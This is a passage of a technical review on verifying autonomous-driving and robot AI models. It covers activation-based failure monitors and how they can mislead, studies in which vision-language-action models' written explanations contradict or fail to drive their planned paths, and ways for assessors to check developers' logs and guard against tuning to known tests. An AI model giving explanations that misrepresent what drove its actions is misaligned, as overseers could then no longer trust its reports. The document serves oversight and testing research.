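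GTRS predicts separate scores for collisions, staying on the road, progress, obeying traffic lights and other criteria. To link patterns to scores, the researchers set one pattern at a time to its average strength and measured how much each score changed.

As they should, the "car ahead" patterns affected the collision scores, and more strongly for paths that would have hit the car. But one of them also affected the traffic-light score. In the recordings, a car close ahead often means a queue at a junction, so the model had learned to score compliance with traffic lights partly from the car in front. A test in which the car stops behind another vehicle at a red light wouldn't reveal this. The tester would need to present the red light and the queue separately.

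NAVSIM, the benchmark described in the previous section, also wouldn't reveal that GTRS uses the wrong cue, because GTRS still scored 99.9% on it for obeying traffic lights.

In iPad, removing the rear camera's image left the patterns unchanged, and Motzkus and Bernhard could not measure any influence of that camera on the model's predictions. If the model changes lanes safely while a vehicle is approaching from behind, the rear camera probably did not affect its decision.

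They also switched off three patterns in GTRS that seemed harmful. The model's overall NAVSIM score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, and its score for staying on the road rose from 0.746 to 0.875, but its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The patterns clearly affected the model's choices, but the higher overall score is poor evidence of better perception because the car had also become more cautious. The decomposition also loses some information. Inserting the autoencoder had already lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496, so its patterns describe a slightly altered model.

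A name given to an internal pattern on the basis of a few striking scenes may not fit other scenes. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used a stricter naming rule for robot arms. They fixed a list of possible names in advance, gave a pattern a name only if the named fact was true almost every time the pattern was active, and checked the name again on new runs. To test whether the robot acted on a pattern, they held the pattern at a high value while the robot moved. For 12 of 14 movement patterns in the model OpenVLA, the robot then moved in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, compared with at most 25% before.

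The method can distinguish perception errors from decision errors. Suppose a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. The robot may have misjudged the bowl's position, or judged it correctly and closed too early, and these look the same from outside. If the pattern for "about to close" is active while the pattern for "near the bowl" isn't, the method classifies the failure as a decision error. If "near the bowl" were active while the gripper was still far away, the failure would be a perception error. In principle, a tester could apply the same comparison to successful runs and look for grasps in which "near the bowl" was never active.

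### Monitors that predict failure

A failure monitor reads a model's activations while the model drives and scores how likely it is to fail. Researchers usually rate monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor.

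Suppose a monitor scores two failures at 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The failure has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a failure and a success, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC does not depend on where the team sets the alarm threshold, so a monitor with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tests whether a monitor needs access to a model's internal activations. It studies LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from camera images, and the end-to-end model VAD. For each model, it compares a monitor trained on activations with one trained on information available outside the network. This information is the lane map for LaneSegNet, and the planned path, ego state and command to turn or go straight for VAD. The table gives the AUROC of each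 monitor.

| Failure to predict | Activations only | Outside information only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane map wrong by more than 0.5 m on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Path more than 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Path within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Path touches the road boundary when the human's didn't | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

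Adding activations to the outside information never produced a statistically clear improvement. The result for the second row is partly circular, because the error calculation uses the planned path. This circularity doesn't apply in the same way to the last two rows, where the outside information contains neither the other road users nor the map.

The conclusion depends on comparing the activations with a strong baseline. In a related test that also counted collisions as failures, VAD's activations scored 0.844, higher than the planned path with the command (0.815) or the ego state with the command (0.753). But the planned path, ego state and command together scored 0.900. A team that had tried only one of the weaker combinations would have concluded that it needed the activations. Advani and colleagues used simple monitors, two models and open-loop tests, so a better method might still extract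 additional information from the activations.

A monitor can also achieve a high AUROC by recognising a type of situation. In predicting whether VAD's path would end in the wrong direction, a monitor given only the command scored 0.795. Such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so predicting them was mostly a matter of recognising turns. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance.

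Predicting failure is therefore a different task from establishing what the model perceived. A monitor may give a high score because of rain, a turn or a high speed, so a tester can't infer from the score whether the model registered the pedestrian. Training a monitor on outcomes makes accidental passes even harder to find. If the model often misses stationary vehicles but never hits them, as DiffusionDrive did in the tests described earlier, each miss counts as a success in the training data, and the monitor learns to treat such misses as safe.

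Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, report better results for activations. Their monitor reads what three end-to-end models represent about other road users, the car itself and the map, and predicts whether, within two seconds, the car will crash, run a red light, ignore a stop sign or leave its route. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, it reached an AUROC of 0.833 on the model DriveTransformer, compared with 0.715 for a monitor that detected sudden changes in the car's plans and controls.

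Part of that gap came from how the monitors were trained. When the researchers trained the second monitor on examples of failures too, its score rose to 0.791. Their own monitor had also learned from labels for the type of failure, and without these its score fell to 0.793, almost the same as the second monitor's.

The choice of threshold also mattered. With thresholds fixed before the final test, the activation monitor gave a warning before 43.7% of DriveTransformer's failures. The untrained monitor of plans and controls did so before 60.1%, with slightly fewer false alarms. On UniAD, the activation monitor warned of 76.5% of failures and the untrained monitor 55.7%. On VAD, the figures were 81.2% and 69.8%.

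The two studies don't contradict each other because they made different comparisons. Liang and colleagues compared complete monitors and say that their results don't establish a general ranking of internal and output-based information. Advani and colleagues added activations to a strong set of outputs. A team that only wants warnings should probably start with the outputs, which are easier to obtain, and add activations if they improve the result on its own system.

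The activation monitor also relied heavily on information about the car itself. On new routes, removing that information from the fitted DriveTransformer monitor lowered its AUROC from 0.807 to 0.716, while removing information about other road users lowered it only to 0.785. Liang and colleagues caution against reading this as a causal explanation, but a monitor that depends so much on the car's own state would be a poor check on whether the model noticed a cyclist.

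A tester looking for accidental passes should instead train a probe on ground truth and apply it to runs that passed. Suppose the model missed the pedestrian in 20 of 1,000 passing runs, and the probe is right 95% of the time whether or not the model registered the pedestrian. The probe flags 19 of the 20 real misses and 49 of the other 980 runs, so only 28% of the flagged runs are real misses. But the tester then needs to run counterfactual tests on only 68 runs instead of 1,000.

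## Judging a system's own written explanation

Some vision-language-action models write a sentence such as "a pedestrian is entering, so I will slow down" before they plan a path. If such a model has no list of objects, a tester might want to use the sentence as a record of what the model perceived, since reading a sentence is much easier than training a probe.

A driving model's written explanation, such as "braking because a pedestrian is entering the road," has to pass three tests, and a model can pass any one of them while failing the others. The explanation must be true of the scene, it must change when the scene changes, and the car's action must depend on it. A model that writes "pedestrian" at every crosswalk will often be right, but it fails the second test because it writes the same thing after the tester removes the pedestrian.

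The way developers train these models is one reason to doubt their explanations. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how example explanations were written for an NVIDIA driving model of the same name. Annotators watched recordings of human driving, looked for causes in the two seconds before a decision, used the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and wrote a sentence linking the two. Language models such as GPT-5 did the same for most of the data. The sentences are therefore an observer's account of why a driver acted, and a model that learns to imitate them may plan its own path for other reasons.

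### Is the explanation true?

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a model to write a scene description, a justification and a decision before planning a path. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each description with the camera view in about 20,000 scenes. The descriptions fitted the scene in 51.7% of cases when the model had been rewarded only for accurate paths, and in 69.2% when it had also been rewarded for consistency. The average path error was similar, at 4.17 and 4.32 metres respectively, so path accuracy was a poor guide to whether the descriptions were accurate. Some of the apparent errors may be Gemini's, since it agreed with the majority of human annotators in 78 of 90 examples.

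A fixed form is easier to check than free text. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) had a model fill in a fact sheet with entries such as the colour of the traffic light and the free distance ahead. On real images, the model found 87% of road users within 20 metres but only 65% of red lights. In 20% of the scenes where the car had to stop, the model reported a clear road.

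Free text also leaves things out. The example sentences for Alpamayo-R1 include only factors that influenced the decision, so if the model doesn't mention a person on the pavement, it may have missed them or treated them as irrelevant. The phrase "a pedestrian is entering" gives no position or speed, so a tester can't use it to check whether the software confirmed the pedestrian by 17 metres, as the earlier perception criterion required.

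Asking for a longer explanation may not make it more accurate. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 general-purpose models 544 questions that people find easy, more than half of them with images. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31%) or miscounted objects (23%).

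More reasoning helped much less with images than with symbols. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered four related questions correctly on all four tries. With more reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. These were not driving tests, and a language model assigned the causes of the errors, but the results still show that a model can reason carefully from a misread image.

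### Does it change with the scene?

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues edited images to remove objects that three models had named as reasons for their actions. They prepared these edits for 104 objects named by AutoVLA, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 157 by its successor, Alpamayo-1.5. After the edits, the models' explanations no longer mentioned the missing objects.

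The models' planned paths did not always follow their new explanations. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but it planned almost the same path as before. This example shows that a model's planned path can contradict its explanation, but not how often this happens.

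The objects disappeared from the text, which is good news, but Manalu and colleagues could remove only objects that the models had already mentioned. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the models overlook pedestrians. To test that, a tester has to add a pedestrian and see whether the model mentions them.

Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to insert fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 responded appropriately in its text in 16.9% of cases and in its path in 15.4%. It did both and attributed its response to the hazard in only 4.6%. These percentages correspond to 11, 10 and 3 cases out of 65. A tester who looked only at the path would have passed all ten cases where the path was appropriate, although in about seven of them the text didn't account for it.

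Foutter and colleagues' own model, which they had trained for consistency, scored 7.6%. They describe this as 1.6 times Alpamayo's result, but the difference is only two cases, five against three. None of the models was trained on generated images, which may partly explain the low scores.

A system's written explanation can also stay the same while its action changes. Jain and colleagues cite a study in which small changes to the images altered Alpamayo-R1's actions, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while its written reasons stayed the same.

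### Does the action depend on it?

Manalu and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning affects the path it plans. They let each model write its reasoning, replaced some or all of it, and had the model plan a path from the altered text and the unchanged images. They used AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5 and ORION, with 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV, though not every model was run on both datasets.

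Two of the five edits removed the content, one by deleting the text and the other by replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length. The remaining three changed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". One had a language model rewrite the decision, one negated it with a template, and one copied in a decision from another scene.

A model may react to any change of wording, so the researchers also paraphrased the text without changing its meaning. For each scene, they calculated

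effect = path shift after the edit − path shift after the paraphrase,

where the path shift is the average distance between corresponding points on the new path and the original one. They then divided the effect by the shift that resulted from blanking the model's cameras. The table gives the results as percentages of that shift.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
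|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. This isn't surprising for ORION, because its planner uses an internal summary and doesn't use the written text directly. Only one of the three changed decisions had a strong effect on Alpamayo-R1. All three affected Alpamayo-1.5, which has the same architecture but was also trained with reinforcement learning. The largest effect on Alpamayo-1.5 was 19.46% of the effect of blanking the text.

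Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling between text and action is weak, but this is hard to judge from the blanking scale because it doesn't show how far the path should have moved. For Alpamayo-1.5, 19.46% on that scale is an average shift of 0.64 metres. That would be plenty for a change from "nudge left" to "nudge right" but tiny for a change from "stop" to "keep going", since after six seconds a car that stopped after 10 metres would be 50 metres behind one that continued at 10 m/s. A tester should therefore report the effect separately for each kind of manoeuvre.

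A strong effect isn't always desirable either, because the edited text often contradicts the images. A car that drove on because someone had changed its text to "the road is clear" would be dangerous. A planner that checks the text against the images should resist some of these edits.

Text that has no effect on the path can still be a useful record if the same internal perception produces both. Moving a speedometer's needle by hand doesn't change the car's speed, but the needle normally shows that speed accurately. To use the text as a record, the tester needs evidence that it and the path come from the same perception.

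### The decoupling hypothesis

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) argue in *More Than Meets the Eye?* that a model's written reasoning often doesn't guide its plans. Under their Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, current training methods produce the reasoning as a by-product. The model is thought to plan mainly from shortcuts in its text inputs, such as its speed and recent path, and to largely ignore both the images and its own reasoning.

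Several versions of a model were trained on about 50,000 driving samples and compared in closed-loop simulation, where other road users did not react to the car. The scores below are for three-second plans.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, written reasoning and all text inputs | 92.4 |
| No written reasoning | 92.6 |
| No written reasoning and no images | 92.5 |
| Written reasoning, but no ego state, recent path or navigation | 79.2 |

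The drop in the last row is weak evidence of a shortcut, because any planner needs to know its own speed. The blind version's score is stronger evidence but, like AD-MLP's earlier score, it also suggests that the test is weak. Such a test can't show whether another model would use its reasoning when the right action depends on the road.

Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained versions doesn't show whether one fixed model depends on what it writes. Song and colleagues also tested a fixed model by replacing the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one, and its score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. But the score may not be sensitive enough to reflect a change in the path, for the same reason that the blind version did well.

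Song and colleagues' best evidence comes from reversing the sideways part of the car's recent path in the input, so that a leftward drift became a rightward one. In every output they inspected, the model's explanation then contradicted its planned path. For example, the model wrote a correct explanation for turning left but planned a right turn. In this test, the text and the path clearly had different sources, and the text would have been a misleading guide to the action.

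The hypothesis fits AutoVLA and ORION better than Alpamayo-1.5, whose path changed with the meaning of its text. Outside driving, a system's actions can depend much more strongly on its written reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent received its own prompt together with most of the reasoning from a different decision. In 68.9% of 396 such pairs, the agent's preferred action matched the inserted reasoning. Developers and testers therefore have to measure this dependence for each model.

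### Left, right and the end of the path

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' planned paths matched the directions in their written explanations. In the unedited scenes where an explanation had the vehicle moving left or right, they recorded which side the path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
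|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | – |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the stated direction barely helps predict which side the path reaches. That is true of the path's endpoint, but the endpoint is a poor measure of a brief nudge to one side.

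*Alpamayo-R1* defines an in-lane nudge as a temporary offset that gives an obstacle more room. The model plans about six seconds ahead, long enough for the car to pass the obstacle and return to the middle of its lane. It describes the path relative to the car's starting position and heading, so a bend in the road can determine whether the path ends to the left or right.

Suppose a car at 10 m/s writes that it will nudge left, moves half a metre left around a truck, and returns to the middle. If the road bends gently to the right with a radius of 1,000 metres, the road shifts right by 60² / (2 × 1,000), or 1.8 metres, over the 60 metres the car covers. Because the path ends to the right, the measure counts the run as a contradiction even though the car did what it wrote.

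A path's endpoint works well for checking the stated direction of a turn or a full lane change. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths ended about two lane widths apart, which suggests that many of them were turns or full lane changes. The Alpamayo examples that Manalu and colleagues print are nudges. If most of Alpamayo's other manoeuvres were also nudges, about half of its paths would end on the stated side whether or not the car had nudged as stated. The comparison between the models may therefore partly reflect differences in the types of manoeuvre.

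A better measure would be the car's greatest distance from the middle of its lane as it passes the obstacle. The tester could also compare the path with one planned after removing the obstacle, which would cancel out the bend. Until someone repeats the count this way, the scene in which Alpamayo-1.5 reversed its stated direction but kept its path is better evidence of a disconnect between explanation and path than the 71 out of 155, though it is only one scene.

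### Making a planner use the facts

If a model's text doesn't affect how the car drives, engineers can try to change that. Jain and colleagues added their fact sheet in two ways to an existing end-to-end planner, Drive-JEPA, which they left unchanged. They scored the results on navhard, a difficult test set from the NAVSIM benchmark.

The researchers first gave the facts to learned components that helped choose a path. One component changed its choice in more than a third of frames when they removed the facts, so it was using them. But the facts did not detectably improve the driving. The component scored 35.5 with them and 36.7 without them, a difference within the margin of error.

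Second, they added a rule-based check that rejected any path that contradicted the model's own facts, such as one that crossed the stop line at a red light. This raised the planner's score from 41.2 to 43.6. To find out whether the facts were responsible, they compared the check with a control that changed the path in the same frames without using any facts. The check scored 2.0 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 4.2. When the check used exact facts from the map and annotations instead, it beat its corresponding control by 3.6 points, and the interval excluded zero. Correct facts can improve a path, but the experiment doesn't establish that the model's own facts were accurate enough to help.

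The check altered the path in 1,221 frames, and the simulator confirmed the stated reason in only 40% of them. In a later version, which limited only how far the car could travel, some wrong distances prevented failures just as correct ones did. Jain and colleagues suggest that the benefit came from stopping earlier. A car that avoids a collision because its software reported an obstacle that wasn't there has passed by accident, even though it acted on its written reason for stopping.

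### Using the text to find faults

A false explanation is more useful to a tester than a true one. If a self-driving car writes "the road is clear" and then passes a pedestrian safely, it may have acted correctly by accident, and the tester knows to investigate that run. If it writes "a pedestrian is entering" and slows, the tester still has to find out whether it would have slowed without the pedestrian.

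Written reasoning can also help separate perception errors from decision errors. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,650 multiple-choice questions about 1,295 images from front-facing cameras, with separate questions on objects, the wider scene and the right decision. GPT-4.1, now an old model, picked the object that mattered most in 67.5% of cases and the best action in 57.0%. For the two models examined most closely, scores on perception and decision questions were only weakly correlated.

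The models also had to write out their reasoning, and the researchers sorted the errors in it into nine types. Some were errors of perception, such as overlooking a turn signal, inventing an object or misjudging a distance, while others were errors of decision, such as drawing an illogical conclusion from a correct observation or putting speed before a pedestrian's safety. Logical errors were the most common type in both models. Some correct answers came with faulty reasoning, which scoring the answers alone would not have revealed.

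In contrast, Kelly and colleagues found mostly visual errors. They tested much newer models, whose reasoning may have improved faster than their vision, but they also used different questions.

Sorting explanations by hand is slow, so Tang and colleagues trained a small model to do it. It chose exactly the same labels as the human annotators for 65% of 180 explanations, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1. This is accurate enough to suggest which runs to examine first, but not to decide what went wrong in any of them. The labels also describe faults in the written explanation, and if the driving model didn't use that explanation to plan its path, fixing those faults may not change how the car drives.

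A program can also search for runs in which the text contradicts the path. Foutter and colleagues trained one to judge whether the path matched the stated decision, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent examples) was 88%. It was less reliable, at 81%, in judging whether the scene description matched the images, so testers should use ground truth for that comparison where possible.

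Even a perfectly consistent explanation doesn't prove that the model acted on it, because the model may have computed the path separately. A program that checks for consistency is therefore better at flagging suspicious runs than at clearing the rest. Like a probe, it can help choose which passing runs need counterfactual tests, though the tester should also include a random sample of the runs it didn't flag. The check requires a log of the exact text the model wrote with each path, since a rerun may produce a different explanation.

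## Giving an outside assessor evidence that can be checked

A developer can apply all the methods described so far to its own system. An outside assessor, such as a regulator, a fleet buyer or a test house, often sees only how the vehicle behaves. The developer holds the logs, chooses the observation points and decides which runs to submit. Even an honest developer can submit the wrong data, such as the detector's output instead of the planner's input.

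The company applying for approval may not have the logs either. In October 2026, British officials examined the idea of approving driving systems separately from vehicles, so a supplier could sell one approved system to several carmakers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, their paper lists withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the possible problems.

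### Four levels of access

The strongest claim an assessor can make depends on what the assessor can examine. In the table, each level includes the ones above it.

| Access | Strongest claim about a car that stops for a pedestrian | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | The car stops when the pedestrian is there and drives on when the assessor removes them | The software may have taken the pedestrian for something else |
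| Driver's display | The system had registered a pedestrian by the time the symbol appeared | The planner may not use what the display shows |
| Object logs | The software reported the right class, position and speed in time | The list may be a side output that doesn't affect the path |
| Model internals | Information about the pedestrian reached the layers that choose the path, and changing it moved the path | The information may concern something that often appears with pedestrians |

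An assessor needs control over the scene to check the claim in the first row. Videos of 100 passed runs show only that the car acted acceptably in those runs. On a test track, the assessor can remove the pedestrian and run the scene again. Control over the scenes can therefore be more useful than extra logs, which seldom show what the action depended on.

An assessor can also measure the scene without the developer's help. Euro NCAP's *On Road Evaluation Sensing System and Guidance* describes equipment for doing this in a programme that rates new cars for buyers. It has a lidar, which scans ten times a second, and four cameras, one of which films the dashboard. At the minimum rate of 20 frames a second, the dashboard camera can time the appearance of a pedestrian symbol to within 0.05 seconds, or half a metre of travel at 10 m/s. But the assessor doesn't know how long the car takes to draw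 the symbol, so a late symbol doesn't prove a late detection.

### Checking a developer's log

An assessor who does receive object logs needs some assurance that they are complete and unaltered. One workable procedure has five steps.

1. The developer freezes the software before the test and gives the assessor its hash, a short code calculated from the files. Changing the files changes the hash.
2. The assessor records each scene with separate instruments and keeps the recordings private.
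3. At the end of each run, the car sends the assessor a hash of its perception record.
4. The developer hands over the records of all runs, including aborted ones. The assessor checks the hashes and compares the records with the reference.
5. The assessor picks several runs at random and watches the developer replay the sensor data through the frozen software. The resulting object lists should match the logs, apart from small differences in timing.

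The hashes show that nobody edited a log after the run, but they don't show that the planner used what was logged. A car could write one list for the assessor and use another to drive, and the replay would reproduce both. In a staged system, the assessor can ask the developer to delete the pedestrian from the planner's input during a replay. If the planned braking disappears, the planner was using that entry.

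### The United Nations rules

The United Nations has produced two closely related sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted the new framework on 24 June 2026.

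Regulation No. 185 was still not in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The global regulation has no direct legal force. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country goes through its own process to adopt all or part of it. NHTSA is separately collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

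A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the draft UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The draft covers perception only in general terms. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, quotes a requirement to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. The draft sets no numerical limits, such as a distance by which the system must detect a pedestrian. A car that brakes for a pedestrian it has classified as a barrier has arguably detected an object and responded to it, so it could meet this requirement by accident.

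Authorities can require demonstrations, audits or further tests, as Sidley notes, so they have a way to ask for perception records. How much they learn will depend on what the manufacturer's safety case claims and how closely they question those claims. British officials have also found requirements in Regulation No. 185 that it has no provision for assessing. A guidance document on evidence went to the forum's November session, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

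### What the data recorder keeps

The rules also require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the DSSAD stores time-stamped events, such as the driving system switching on or off, and more detailed vehicle and sensor data around triggers such as collisions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that authorities must be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard. The manufacturer must supply the information needed to interpret the data.

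GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that the working group on recorders approved definitions for "detected objects" in February 2026. The group also agreed to make camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In the Tempe crash, this window would have covered the whole sequence of changing labels, but the images would have shown only the woman and her bicycle. An investigator could get the labels only from a record of the software's output.

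The recorder is mainly useful for investigating crashes, because an accidental pass usually doesn't trigger it. Letting the assessor trigger it by hand during tests would make the same data available for passed runs.

Monitoring in service can also miss perception errors when it measures only behaviour. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision separated crashes from normal driving with AUROCs of 0.883 and 0.832, respectively. These measures would probably flag a late detection that left the car little room, but not a missed pedestrian whom the car passed at a safe distance.

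### Other rules and standards

The European Union has had a regulation for fully automated vehicles since 2022. In addition to performance requirements and tests, it requires documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, centers on the safety case. Koopman, who had called for observability points in 2018, was its principal author. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, for example because a camera can't distinguish a pedestrian from a dark background. It calls such weaknesses "functional insufficiencies" and the circumstances that expose them "triggering conditions". ISO/PAS 8800 applies safety engineering to AI components in road vehicles.

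The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for evidence that developers chose suitable data and that the trained model works as intended. Its guidance also covers explanations for users and recordings for later investigation.

Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) addresses perception more directly than most such documents. It guides manufacturers who submit "evidence of perception performance" in adverse conditions and includes a section on object classification. However, it is meant to support Euro NCAP's ratings, and the manufacturer supplies the evidence.

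| Document | Evidence about perception | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Detection is a requirement, but the evidence depends largely on the safety case | Regulation awaiting the end of the objection period; global rule open to national adoption |
| EU regulation on fully automated vehicles | Behavioural tests plus the manufacturer's safety documents | In force |
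| UL 4600 | Required as part of the safety case | Voluntary; third edition, 2023 |
| ISO 21448 | Required; verification of sensing is separate from that of planning | Voluntary; published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Required when an AI component performs perception | Voluntary specification; published in 2024 |
| US defence guidebook on testing autonomous systems | Recommended through "cognitive instrumentation" | Guidance; published in 2025 |
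| EASA guidance on machine learning | Expected when a learned component performs perception | Guidance from 2024; formal specifications proposed in 2025 |
| Euro NCAP template | Requested, including evidence on object classification | Version 1.1, July 2026; used for ratings |

Most of this evidence concerns whether perception was correct or whether the vehicle behaved safely, and less of it concerns the link between the two. The defence guidebook comes closest to covering that link because it advises recording reasoning and planning as well as perception.

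### A safety case for "passed for the right reason"

A developer can explicitly claim that the system acts correctly because it perceives correctly. For example, the main claim might be that, on dry roads at up to 36 km/h, the car stops for crossing pedestrians because it has perceived them correctly. The table divides this claim into smaller ones, and all its results are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
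|---|---|---|
| The software perceives the pedestrian correctly and in time | In 300 fresh scenes, it reports the right class and position from 17 metres onwards, as checked against the assessor's reference | The error rate could still be 1%, and few scenes include wheelchair users |
| The car slows because of that report | In 60 of these scenes, chosen at random, the car drives on without the pedestrian, and deleting the pedestrian from the planner's input in a replay removes the braking | The link could still be absent in 5% of scenes, and a replay may differ from live driving |
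| The car stops safely | It stops without contact in all 300 scenes | The failure rate could still be 1%, and no pedestrian in the tests runs |
| The results apply to the car on sale | The hash of its software matches the tested version | Any update reopens the question |

Each percentage is an upper limit at 95% confidence, calculated as in the earlier discussion of sample sizes. In the worst case, the failures never overlap and add up to 7%, so at least 93% of such runs are genuine passes. All three limits hold together with at least 85% confidence. These figures apply only to scenes like those the assessor sampled.

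The calculation also shows that checking the link in more scenes would help more than adding runs judged on behaviour alone. If the assessor checked it in all 300 scenes and found no failures, the guaranteed share of genuine passes would rise from 93% to 97%. Ten times as many behaviour-only runs would raise that share by less than one percentage point.

Suppose that in one of the 300 scenes, the software confirmed the pedestrian only at 12 metres, and the car avoided contact because the pedestrian stepped back. This run would support a safety case based on collisions, but here it is evidence against the first claim and raises the upper limit on the perception error rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The developer should also find out why the detection was late, since a repeatable cause, such as a dark coat, matters more than the small change in the percentage.

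The argument is harder to make for an end-to-end model. The developer might rely on a probe for the first claim, but a probe that is right 95% of the time can't establish that perception errors occur in fewer than 1% of scenes. Changing the scene can still support part of the second claim. If the other evidence is weak, the developer should claim only that the car responds to the pedestrian's presence, and leave open what the model represents the pedestrian as.

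### Tuning to a known test

A developer who knows the test in advance can prepare the system for it. This can be cheating, as with the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. More often, engineers fix whatever fails in the published test scenes. After several rounds, the software may reliably detect one dummy on one track without having become much better at detecting people.

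An assessor can measure this effect by generating 200 scenes under the same rules, publishing a random 100 and keeping the rest secret. Suppose a car later passes 98 of the published scenes and 86 of the secret ones. If knowing the scenes made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time. The perception records can then help locate the cause. If detections are worse in the secret scenes, the detector has probably overfitted. If they are equally good, the developer may have tuned the planner to the published distances and speeds.

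A test scene stays secret only until its first use, because the car's cameras record it, so the assessor needs a way to keep producing new ones. Five speeds, six starting positions, eight sets of clothing, four kinds of lighting and three obstructions give 2,880 combinations. The assessor could publish these options, wait until the developer has frozen the software, and then draw 60 combinations at random. Developers would know what their cars must handle without knowing the exact tests. To compare several cars fairly, the assessor can test them all on the same draw before releasing any results.

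Some scenes should also come from recorded traffic, because a list of options contains only what its author thought of.

SAE, an engineering association, proposed in April 2026 that the UN rules explicitly allow an assessor to request tests of situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the assessor could also vary the starting conditions, the range of values and the assumptions about the environment. This would make it harder for a manufacturer to submit only favourable scenes. However, the additional tests would follow protocols agreed with the manufacturer. If these specify every scene, the manufacturer can tune the system to those scenes too, so it would be better to agree on the ranges and scoring and let the assessor choose the exact values.

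### The developers' objections

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A detailed log can show the distance at which each sensor loses a pedestrian, which would interest competitors and opposing lawyers. Activations and trained weights reveal much more. An assessor can reduce the risk by reading the logs on the developer's premises and taking away only the hashes and scores. For many checks, the class, position, speed and timestamps of each reported object are enough, and these reveal little about how the developer trained the network.

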